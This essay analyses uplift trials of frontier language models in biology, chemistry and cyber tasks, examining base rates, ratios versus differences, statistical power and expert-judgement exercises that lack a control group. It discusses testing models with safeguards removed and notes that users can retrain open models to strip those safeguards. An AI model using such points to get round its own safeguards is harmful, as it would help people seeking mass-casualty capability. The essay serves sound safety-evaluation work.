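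Extra time can also get into the comparison by accident. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans. The researchers compared people who had the model from the start with people who had only the web, which is the subtraction in the formula. They also gave some of the web-only planners the model on a second day and compared their revised plans with their first ones.

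Nobody revised a plan using only the web, so the before-and-after gain from revision includes whatever a second day of work would have added anyway. This flaw matters less than it otherwise would because Gupta and colleagues count an improvement as material only if it appears in both comparisons.

### Whether the groups differ only in the model

A purchase counts the same in either group, but success on a task often depends on a grader, so researchers need the same task, the same scoring rules and graders who don't know which group they are marking. Hong and colleagues shuffled the two groups' samples together before testing them, and scored most of the work with laboratory instruments. They also gave everyone the same four-hour course in using language models before assigning the groups. If only the model group had taken it, the difference in success rates would have included the effect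 of the course.

Written work is harder to grade fairly. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or length without improving the skill the test is meant to measure. Hiding each writer's group from the graders doesn't solve this, because the fluency is in the text they are marking.

People in an advertiser's holdout don't know they are in one, but participants in an uplift trial immediately find out which group they are in because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, there is no placebo for a language model. People with the model may try harder because they expect to do well. People without it may lose heart, which inflates the difference between the groups, or work harder to prove they don't need it, which shrinks the difference.

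Paskov and colleagues conclude from their interviews that researchers must choose whether to treat such *expectancy effects* as a distortion or as part of realistic AI use. The right choice is probably different for each group. People who use a model outside a trial also know they are using it, so any confidence this gives them is part of what the model adds. Discouragement in the control group is an artefact of the trial, because someone planning something with only a search engine doesn't normally know that a researcher has just given somebody else a better tool.

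The evidence from the laboratory trial is mildly reassuring. The two groups worked in separate rooms and reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout. But between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models came to think the models had helped them less.

Motivation matters even if it is equal in both groups. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants do. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks an hourly rate, with no reward for correct answers. That gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist with a hard question.

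### People who barely use the model

An ad platform largely decides who sees an ad, whereas participants in a trial decide how much to use the model. In the laboratory trial, usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. The reported difference is an assignment effect, so it averages over everyone assigned to the model group, however much they used the model.

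Advertisers estimate an ad's effect on the people who saw it by dividing the effect of being assigned to the ad group by the share of that group who saw the ad. The same calculation can work in an uplift trial. If 80% of the model group opened the model at least once and the group's success rate is 10 points higher than the internet-only group's, the effect on those who opened it is 12.5 points, provided that access had no effect on the rest.

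The calculation goes wrong if researchers set a stricter threshold for what counts as use. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of counting participants as compliant only if they used the tool for more than 80% of tasks. Someone who used it for half the tasks would not count as compliant, but may still have succeeded because of it. Dividing by the compliant share would then attribute that success to the compliant participants and overstate the tool's effect on them.

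Comparing heavy users of the models with light ones doesn't isolate the models' effect, because participants chose how much to use them. Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't has the same fault. Hong and colleagues compared heavy and light users for the cell-growing task and found that people who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed, which they take as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. But participants who were struggling may have asked more questions.

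### With safeguards or without

Companies train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add filters that block whatever gets through. Researchers can test a model with these safeguards on or off, and the choice changes the estimand:

- *What deployment adds:* E[Y(model with safeguards, and internet)] − E[Y(internet)]
- *What the model could add:* E[Y(model without safeguards, and internet)] − E[Y(internet)]

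Suppose the 30% in the four-group example came from a model with its safeguards turned off, and people using the public version succeed 23% of the time. The model adds 10 points without safeguards and 3 in its public version, so the safeguards remove 7.

Anthropic removed the safeguards for its attack-planning trials, and Hong and colleagues used models without the filters known as safety classifiers. Zhang and colleagues left ordinary safeguards in place, but 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted. In Gupta and colleagues' first round of testing, a pre-release model exceeded the threshold for material uplift in one of the four weapon categories. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, it no longer exceeded the thresholds in a second round.

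The deployment figure is more relevant for a model that people can reach only through a company's servers, as long as the safeguards hold. For an open model, the safeguards-off figure is usually the better guide. Kapoor and colleagues note that users can retrain such models to remove the safeguards, and that a developer can't recall downloaded copies.

Anthropic says it switches off safeguards to assess a model's maximum capabilities more accurately. A trial without safeguards still doesn't measure the maximum, because the result also depends on how well the participants use the model. This is one reason Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case. A trial with safeguards on has a different weakness. Its participants have permission to ask dangerous questions, while a real user risks being noticed by the company's monitoring team.

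### The trial supplies the goal

The two kinds of experiment differ most in what the treatment changes. The shoe shop's ad worked by making some people want to buy shoes. Everyone in the holdout could already have bought them, since they had the money and the shop's address, but 98.4% didn't buy anything.

In an uplift trial, the researchers give participants a reason to attempt the task. Gupta and colleagues assigned each participant a goal, a budget and a page-long profile of an imaginary attacker, including the attacker's life history and motives. Hong and colleagues told participants what to produce and paid them to keep coming back. A shoe shop running its test this way would give every customer cash and instructions to buy a particular pair, give half of them a better map, and count how many came back with the shoes. This would test the map well but wouldn't measure how many people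 want shoes.

The number of real attempts is therefore outside the subtraction. Write N₀ and N₁ for the number of people who attempt something harmful without and with the model available, and p₀ and p₁ for their success rates. The change in successful attempts is

N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ = N₀(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₁

A trial estimates only p₁ − p₀, the difference in success rates with and without the model. Suppose 100 people would try without the model and 20% of them would succeed. If the model raises the success rate to 30% and the number of people trying stays the same, there are 10 more successes. If it also encourages another 50 people to try, there are 25 more, of which the higher success rate among the original 100 accounts for only 10. The number of attempts could also fall. If 40 of the 100 gave up because they believed the company was monitoring its model, and the other 60 used it anyway,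 there would be 18 successes, two fewer than before, even though the trial had correctly found a 10-point uplift.

Nobody knows the direction of this effect for serious misuse. The imagery example suggests that a tool that makes something easy can attract people who would not otherwise have done it. In the laboratory trial, people with models were more likely to start tasks, which hints at the same effect. But those participants had already agreed to spend eight weeks in a laboratory, and starting an assigned task is very different from deciding to hurt someone. Anthropic lists persistence among the real-world factors that its written trials leave out.

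The missing number matters when someone uses a trial result to make a claim about risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies should state the risk a model adds in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks. Reporting uplift in percentage points rather than as a ratio doesn't give the absolute risk, because the points are still per attempt. A successful attempt in a trial also may not lead to harm. Marginal risk as Kapoor and colleagues define it depends on defences too, such as email filters that stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

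Some researchers attempt the wider subtraction with risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a threat into a chain of parameters and uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert opinion to estimate what each would be without language models. It then estimates how much risk language models add. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this method to cyberattacks and biological weapons, with expected harm as the quantity to limit. An uplift trial can inform the success rates in such a model but not the number of attempts, because experimenters can't randomly assign people an intent to cause a disaster. That number has to come from the historical record and judgement.

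## What have trials on written tasks found?

In most published uplift trials on biology, participants write answers to questions or a plan, which are graded against an answer key or by a panel of experts. Written tasks are cheaper and safer to run than laboratory work. In the trials published since 2025, people with a model have usually scored well above people with only the web, but the size of the measured gap depends a good deal on how researchers score the writing.

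### The trials of 2024

The policy research organisation RAND ran one of the first trials, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) describe in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Fifteen teams planned an imaginary attack, some with the internet alone and others with one of two language models as well. The researchers found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above.

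OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts with only the internet. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

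Neither result provides much evidence about current models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting experiments, human experts average about 22%. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic tested in 2026, scores 58% without human help. Trial design has also changed. RAND's teams used the public versions of their models, which sometimes refused to help, whereas Anthropic now usually gives participants a version without safeguards.

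### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, reports a much larger gap. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had research tools and a version of Claude with extended reasoning and no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that awarded points for each key step.

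The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Subtracting the control score leaves 17 percentage points for Sonnet 4 and 38 for Opus 4. Anthropic reports the results as ratios to the control score, 1.70 and 2.53. It adds that the Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one.

The text doesn't define the ± figures. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the interval for the Opus 4 difference runs from about 20 to 56 points, and the one for Sonnet 4 from about 0 to 34. If they are standard errors, the confidence intervals would be about twice as wide, and even the Opus 4 difference would be only borderline significant. The ratios are even less certain, because they divide by the average score of a control group of 8 to 10 people. If that group had averaged 20%, the same 63%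 would have been 3.2 times the control score.

These percentages are also average marks, whereas a shop's purchase rate is the share of customers who bought something. A plan can earn 63% and still be useless. Every participant in Anthropic's trial, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. If Anthropic had counted only plans without critical errors as successes, both groups would have scored 0% and the difference between them would have been zero.

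The 38-point difference means that people with Opus 4 got more of the steps right on paper, not that 38% more people could carry out an attack. The improvement matters if a later model or an expert could supply the remaining steps.

### Eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used eight sets of tasks, so their result depends less on any one marking scheme. They combined two experiments. In one, ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using models for some questions and only the web for others, in alternation. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned 47 people with scientific training and programming experience to work with or without models, typically on one long task each.

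Participants had up to 1.5 hours for most of the multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task, a six-part virology problem. Those with access to AI models could choose among several, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through the study.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval an odds-ratio interval, and the 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio as well. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. The study puts accuracy at about 5% without models and over 17% with them, which gives

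ratio of odds = (17 ÷ 83) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) ≈ 3.9

ratio of accuracies = 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4

Rounding can explain the difference between 3.9 and 4.16, but not the difference between 3.4 and 4.16. A fairer summary is that models made novices about three and a half times as accurate, adding roughly 12 correct answers per hundred questions. With the base rate held at 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to a gain of 7 to 22 correct answers per hundred.

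The average covers very different results on different tasks:

| Task | Web only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| One of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

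The virology test has the highest ratio in the table but a much smaller difference than the coding task. Its ratio is high partly because its base rate is low, and the scoring helps keep it low. To get a question right, a participant has to pick every true statement from a list of 4 to 10 and no false ones. Blind guessing would succeed about 6% of the time on a list of four and almost never on a list of ten, so the web-only novices may have learned very little that helped.

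Zhang and colleagues checked whether the gap came from this strict marking by also counting how many choices a participant would have to change to reach the right answer. This measure gives credit for near misses, and people with models still did better on it.

The web-only group did better on only one task set, the long virology problem, and not significantly so. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they gave everyone the key published paper. Only about 15 people attempted the problem, so a modest benefit from the models could also have gone undetected.

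Participants gave a best guess every half-hour, so the study also helps show whether the models merely made people faster. If they had, the web-only group should have been catching up over time. Its scores stayed largely flat, while scores with models kept rising on most tasks. People could stop early if they were making no progress, but the pattern suggests that a longer deadline wouldn't have closed the gap.

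The main weakness is that the nearly 400 planned answers to the written questions came from the same ten people, too few to represent novices in general. Having each person work under both conditions removes differences in ability between the groups, but it also lets knowledge carry over. Someone who learned a technique from a model on Monday could use it on a web-only question on Tuesday, which would raise the base rate and shrink the difference.

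Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. On the virology test, for example, the experts averaged 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the comparison mixes the effect of the models with the effects of extra time and different people.

### When the model does better without the novice

Models alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model got 49.2% of questions right by itself, while novices with models got 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%.

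The difference between the groups therefore doesn't measure what the models can do by themselves. A novice who copied the best model's answers on the molecular biology test would have scored nearly twice as high as the average novice with models. The difference could also grow without any improvement in the models if people learned when to trust them. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In their study, 83% of people with models tried to check the output, though they may not have known enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

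The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, because the researchers identified the best model only after marking its answers. A novice facing several models that disagree doesn't know which to believe, and about half the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing models. The study gives the models' average score on the pathogen test, which was 41.1%. Novices using the models scored 41.3%.

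Novices with models scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. But some of the novices' lead may have come from finding answers, because a few participants discovered that some of the questions were online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on this set early as a result.

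A small difference between the groups in an uplift trial is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because participants using the model may have scored lower than it would have alone. Someone who handed the whole task to the model might do better than the trial's average participant, so researchers should report the model's own score next to the two groups' scores.

### Writing a laboratory protocol with Claude Mythos Preview

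In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with better-trained participants. These biologists had PhD-level training but no background in biological weapons or defence. Each had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

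Six participants had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve also had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Protocols from the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as "significantly better" than those of the internet-only group, but the text gives neither that group's average nor a confidence interval for the difference. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best protocols had two critical failures.

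The results also include an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5 on this task, in which ten people with the model averaged 5.6 critical failures, about one fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. This gap may not reflect a difference between the models, because the Opus 4.5 participants were different people and had four days to complete their 16 hours of work. With groups of ten, chance alone could also produce a gap of this size. Each model's result should be compared only with the control group that worked under the same conditions, which for Opus 4.5 was a separate group of 11.

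Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times as an agent, working alone with a wider set of tools. Those protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists had with the model's help. Five runs are too few to show that the agent was better. Still, on this task PhD-level biologists don't seem to have added much to what the model could write alone, which extends the finding about novices to people with far more training.

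### Cyber tasks

This problem is probably greater in cybersecurity, where a model can carry out an attack itself instead of explaining it to someone. In the trial by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, the gains from having a model were generally not statistically significant.

Models have since become much more independent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model as able, given suitable tools and access, to find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing each stage. If a novice can delegate an attack to a model like this, a trial would mostly measure whether the novice knows how to ask and whether the safeguards hold. The base rate would still be useful because it shows how far the novice would get without the model, but hours of human effort would be a poor guide to what the model contributes.

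### Uplift that nobody subtracted

The Mythos Preview document describes a second "uplift trial", in which ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to develop a detailed scenario for a biological catastrophe with the model's help. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group that worked without the model. Instead, outside experts read the plans and judged how much the model had helped and whether the plans could work. They found no plan that the model had helped greatly and that was also likely to succeed.

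In such an exercise, the graders have to guess what each biologist would have written without the model, instead of subtracting a measured base rate. A shoe shop would be doing the same if it cancelled its holdout group and asked a panel of retailers to decide from the receipts which customers the ad had persuaded.

People are not very good at guessing how much AI helps. The programmers in the trial by Becker and colleagues expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. Experts' judgements can also vary a lot. Anthropic's expert panels rate uplift from 0, meaning no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, meaning rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic reports that when three chemistry experts rated Claude Mythos 5.1, two gave it a 3, comparing it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

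Expert judgments may also be consistently biased. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, but one of them pointed out that this may be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

The experts' judgments of whether a plan would work are more trustworthy, since they can check the plan itself and don't have to imagine another one. But they are judging the plan's quality, and the model may have contributed little to a good plan written by a PhD-level biologist.

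Anthropic's later documents contain both kinds of exercise. For Claude Mythos 5, whose public version with safeguards is called Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran a chemistry trial with a control group. Seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group but gives no scores in the text. If "significant" means statistically significant, the two groups' scores must have barely overlapped. With seven people against three, a standard test that ranks everyone's scores reaches the usual 5% level only if someone with only the internet beats someone with the model in at most one of the 21 possible pairings.

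In the biology trial for the same model, five teams of three had access to the model and rated its help as moderate to high on most steps. Anthropic doesn't describe any team working without it, so this result is again a judgement, with no base rate subtracted.

Another exercise did compare plant disease specialists with other biologists, but both groups had the model. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours designing a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one, and Anthropic concluded that access to Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

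That conclusion needs two more groups, generalists and specialists working without the model. The exercise compared the two only when both had the model, so it can't show whether the model closed a gap between them. If specialists would have scored 60 without it and generalists 20, the model made a very large difference. If both would have scored about 50 on this problem, there was no gap to close. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but that is another imagined base rate.

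When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell which work was theirs. The change in order is unsurprising with so few teams. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought they could not have completed the task without the model, which may well be true, but the exercise didn't test it.

### Which results can be compared

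The trials by RAND and OpenAI, Anthropic's planning, protocol and chemistry trials, and the study by Zhang and colleagues all included people working without a model, so their results show the difference between working with a model and working without one. The scenario exercises, expert panels and crop-disease exercises don't measure that difference, even if their titles suggest otherwise, so their uplift ratings shouldn't appear in the same column.

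Results from the same trial can be compared. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were tested with the same task, rubric and control group, so it is reasonable to say that people did better with the version of Opus 4 they used than with Sonnet 4. Results from different trials are hardly comparable. In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as controls. In the later protocol trial with Opus 4.5, a more capable model, PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high as controls. The task and the participants had both changed, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the newer model was less useful.

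Which of two trials shows more uplift can depend on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. Zhang and colleagues found a higher ratio than Anthropic did in its planning trial (about 3.4 against 2.5) but a smaller difference (12 points against 38). Much of this comes from the base rates. The highest possible ratio is 20 when the control group scores 5% but only 4 when it scores 25%, so Anthropic's trial could not have produced a ratio of 4.16 even if every participant with Claude had written a perfect plan.

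## What can the subtraction show when few people succeed in either group?

Only nine of the 153 people in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues completed the main sequence of tasks, four with AI models and five without. The subtraction gives −1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes, the models could easily have doubled or halved people's chances of completing the sequence. Researchers have therefore learned more from the trial's other measures, such as single tasks and intermediate steps, which need more assumptions.

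### The design and the main result

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. Participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The five tasks were a warm-up with pipettes, three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus), and measuring the RNA in a sample. Together the tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

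Participants received a goal for each task and had to find a procedure, pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked and work on several tasks at once, though they needed living cells before they could start on the virus. Twenty-five people left early or missed more than four of the 39 sessions, but Hong and colleagues kept them in their randomly assigned groups for the main analysis.

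A rough standard error for the difference between 4 of 77 and 5 of 76 is

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038

The 95% confidence interval is −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −8.8 to 6.1 points. This formula is unreliable when successes are this rare. Hong and colleagues used a more reliable one and got −9.9 to 6.9. They also reported the result as a ratio, 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

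The two intervals describe the same nine successes, but the ratio makes the effect look much less certain than the difference does. The interval for the ratio runs from a quarter of the base rate to more than two and a half times it, while the interval for the difference suggests that a gain of more than about seven points is unlikely. Multiplying the observed base rate by 2.62 would give 17.2%, a gain of almost 11 points, which is outside the interval for the difference. The intervals disagree because the base rate is itself uncertain. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

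### A base rate far below the plan

The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To choose a sample size, the designers had to guess the base rate. They assumed that 53% of controls would succeed at the cell task, 58.5% at the DNA task and 42% at the virus task. Completing the sequence requires succeeding at all three. The designers also assumed that people who succeeded with the cells would be somewhat more likely to succeed with the virus, and so expected 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of people with models to complete the sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power.

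The guess for cells was close, since 55% of controls succeeded. But only 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus, and the combined rate fell to 6.6%.

Outside forecasters also expected more successes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. The median forecast was that 12% of controls and 27% of people with models would succeed. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest at 8% and 16%, but they also expected the models to help.

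Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the base rate they observed, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, and tripling them would have raised it to 17.4%. With five successes among the controls, the model group needed 13 to reach statistical significance on the researchers' test, but doubling the odds would have produced nine or ten on average.

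The trial would have needed roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as it had, for 90% power to detect that doubling. Advertisers can add another million customers to a test when purchases are as noisy as Lewis and Rao describe, but adding people to a trial like this one is expensive. It cost $1.9 million with 153 people, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run it.

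### What the null result rules out

If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with 36% power would still have missed the effect 64% of the time. If the models had no effect, the trial would have found no significant gain at least 95% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore only about one and a half times as likely under no effect as under doubled odds, which is weak evidence. The actual counts are a little more informative, because the model group finished slightly behind, but the interval still includes a gain of 5.7 points, the gain that doubled odds would produce.

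The evidence against a very large effect is much better. The designers had assumed a gain of 21.6 points and the median forecasts implied about 15, both far above the interval's upper limit of 6.9. So it is reasonable to conclude that mid-2025 models helped novices complete this sequence much less than most experts expected, but not that they didn't help at all.

### The task that many people completed

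The individual tasks had very different base rates:

| Task | Web only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette | 78% | 82% | +4.2 points | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | +13.6 points | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 points | 0.85 |
| Producing virus | 12% | 18% | +6.3 points | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 points | 1.58 |

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where 53 of 77 people with models succeeded (68.8%) and 42 of 76 without (55.3%). The difference is 13.6 percentage points (interval −1.8 to 28.1), and the ratio is 1.25 (interval 0.97 to 1.62). The models caused an estimated 20% of the model group's successes (13.6 ÷ 68.8), or roughly 10 of the 53.

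All three versions are compatible with no effect. The published P value of 0.059 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only whether the models helped and is easier to pass than the two-sided tests common in medicine. Hong and colleagues also ran the test on four separate tasks without requiring a lower P value for each, arguing that each task measures a distinct skill. If the models had made no difference to any of four unrelated tasks, the chance of at least one P value this low would still have been up to one in five.

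The result looks stronger among the 128 people who attended regularly. Of the 64 with models, 51 grew the cells (79.7%), compared with 40 of the 64 without (62.5%). The difference rises to 17.2 points, and the P value falls to 0.025.

Leaving out irregular attenders didn't change the model group's lead of 11 successes (53 against 42 with them included, 51 against 40 without). It removed two successes from each group, along with 10 failures among the controls and 11 in the model group. The same lead is now divided by smaller groups, and with fewer failures there is also less random variation.

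Regular attenders are worth examining separately, since someone who stops coming in the second week reveals little about what eight weeks with a model can do. But attendance comes after random assignment, so having a model may affect it. Suppose people left the model group because bad advice frustrated them, while controls left because they found summer jobs. Excluding the dropouts would then remove likely failures from one group and a mixture of people from the other, so the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Nearly equal numbers dropped out, 13 with models and 12 without, but the two sets of dropouts could still have differed in this way.

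More people with access to models had living cells, which they needed to attempt the virus task. Part of the 6.3-point gain in virus production may therefore be the cell-growing gain counted again.

### Pooling the tasks

Because successes were rare, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from mild assumptions about plausible effects and updates them with the data. The model estimates a skill level for each participant, and a difficulty and an effect of having AI for each task. It pulls the five estimated effects towards their average, most strongly where there is little data.

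For the core sequence, this analysis estimates a ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), compared with a raw ratio of 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because people with models did better at growing cells and at some of the other tasks, and the calculation treats that as evidence about the whole sequence. This is sensible if the AI helps in similar ways across tasks, but less so if it explains routine procedures well and gives poor specialised advice on assembling DNA, which is roughly what the participants' conversations suggest.

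The better-known figure, 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), is a prediction for a "typical" task of the same general kind, attempted by people who were not in the trial. Its upper limit matches that of the raw ratio by coincidence. Hong and colleagues estimate an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1 and consider effects above 2.6 unlikely.

The prediction assumes that five tasks are enough to estimate how much AI's effect varies between tasks, and that the new task resembles them. It also applies a single ratio to tasks with very different base rates. When 78% of controls succeed, as in the pipette task, the ratio cannot exceed 1.29. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, although the other versions they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates. I would therefore not quote 1.42 as the trial's result, but it adds some support to the view that the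 average effect was modest.

### Counting steps and days

When a trial counts only completed tasks, someone who fails at the last step counts the same as someone who never started. To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people completed the step with models than without.

The steps aren't independent, so that is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses would be. Anyone who reaches step five has also passed steps one to four, so a few people who get further can put their group ahead at every step. A second analysis accounts for this by using only the furthest step each person reached. It puts the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. It assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past each step of a task by the same amount, which may be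 wrong if AI mainly helps people get started.

The researchers had also named one intermediate milestone per task in advance, which protects against choosing favorable steps after seeing the results. People with models reached the milestone more often for cells (75% against 65%), DNA (29% against 24%) and RNA (18% against 9%), and equally often for the virus (13% in both groups). None of these differences was statistically significant.

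Step counts also depend on how researchers decide that someone has completed a step. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the model group's notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many had requested several sets, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 33 used the right materials, and only 29 of those had also chosen a method that could work.

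Twelve people in that group completed the task. If all of the original 56 are counted, 21% succeeded at the remaining laboratory work, which suggests that lack of laboratory training was the main obstacle. The rate rises to 41% if only the 29 are counted, and bad advice then explains more of the failures. The recount doesn't change the final result of 12 successes, but it could raise or lower the difference between the groups at that step, depending on how many controls had also requested more than they needed.

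Time to success distinguishes someone who finished in week three from someone who finished in week eight, which a final count doesn't. In growing cells, the model group averaged 33.3 days and the other group 39.3, a six-day lead with an interval from 1 to 11 days. Anyone who attended throughout and never succeeded counts as having taken the full 53 days. The lead therefore reflects both faster successes and more of them, so it isn't the time AI saved a typical successful person. The method also assumes that people who left early would have progressed like those who stayed.

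For the core sequence, the averages differ by only 0.1 days. Nearly everyone in both groups ran out of time, so there were almost no finishing times to compare.

### When a ratio misleads and when a difference does

Measuring RNA had the highest ratio (1.58), but this came from only eight successes with AI and five without, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.57 to 4.43. The ratio for growing cells was lower (1.25), although there were 11 more successes with AI than without.

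Ratios become unstable as the base rate approaches zero. If the model group and the control group each have about 77 people, and four succeed in the model group and two in the control group, the ratio is 2. With one success in the control group, the ratio is 4, and with none it is undefined. Each one-person change moves the difference in success rates by only 1.3 percentage points. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* puts it, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

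Even a precise ratio can mislead readers who don't see the rates behind it. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* makes this criticism of the factor of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues reported. The criticism is fair about the headline, but an extra 12 correct answers in every hundred is not a trivial gain.

Differences mislead when an outcome is rare and extremely harmful. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. When they asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the laboratory trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%.

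That difference of 0.4 percentage points is too small for any trial to detect, but it adds 400 expected deaths in one year, even if the outbreak kills only the 100,000 people needed to meet the definition. "More than doubled" conveys the change better here, though readers also need the starting point. A quarter of the forecasters began at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, and doubling 1% adds far more expected deaths than doubling 0.005%. These forecasts are judgements about a hypothetical result, so they are better for illustrating the arithmetic than for measuring the danger.

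### When the control group does too well

Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot in 2024 had the opposite problem of too many successes. The procedures were fairly basic, and even the people without Claude did well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on know-how might be less of a barrier than many had supposed, and helped fund the Active Site trial to find out. The tasks in that trial were harder and produced too few successes.

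A pilot this small could hardly have detected uplift on any task. If the eight people were split evenly, a significant result on a pass-or-fail measure would have required all four people with Claude to succeed and all four without it to fail.

Active Site argues that tasks with success rates near 50% are better at revealing differences. Whether that is true depends on what kind of effect the model has. The table gives the approximate power of a trial with 77 people per group, using a one-sided test:

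| Control group's success rate | Power if the model doubles the odds | Power if the model adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 35% | 60% |
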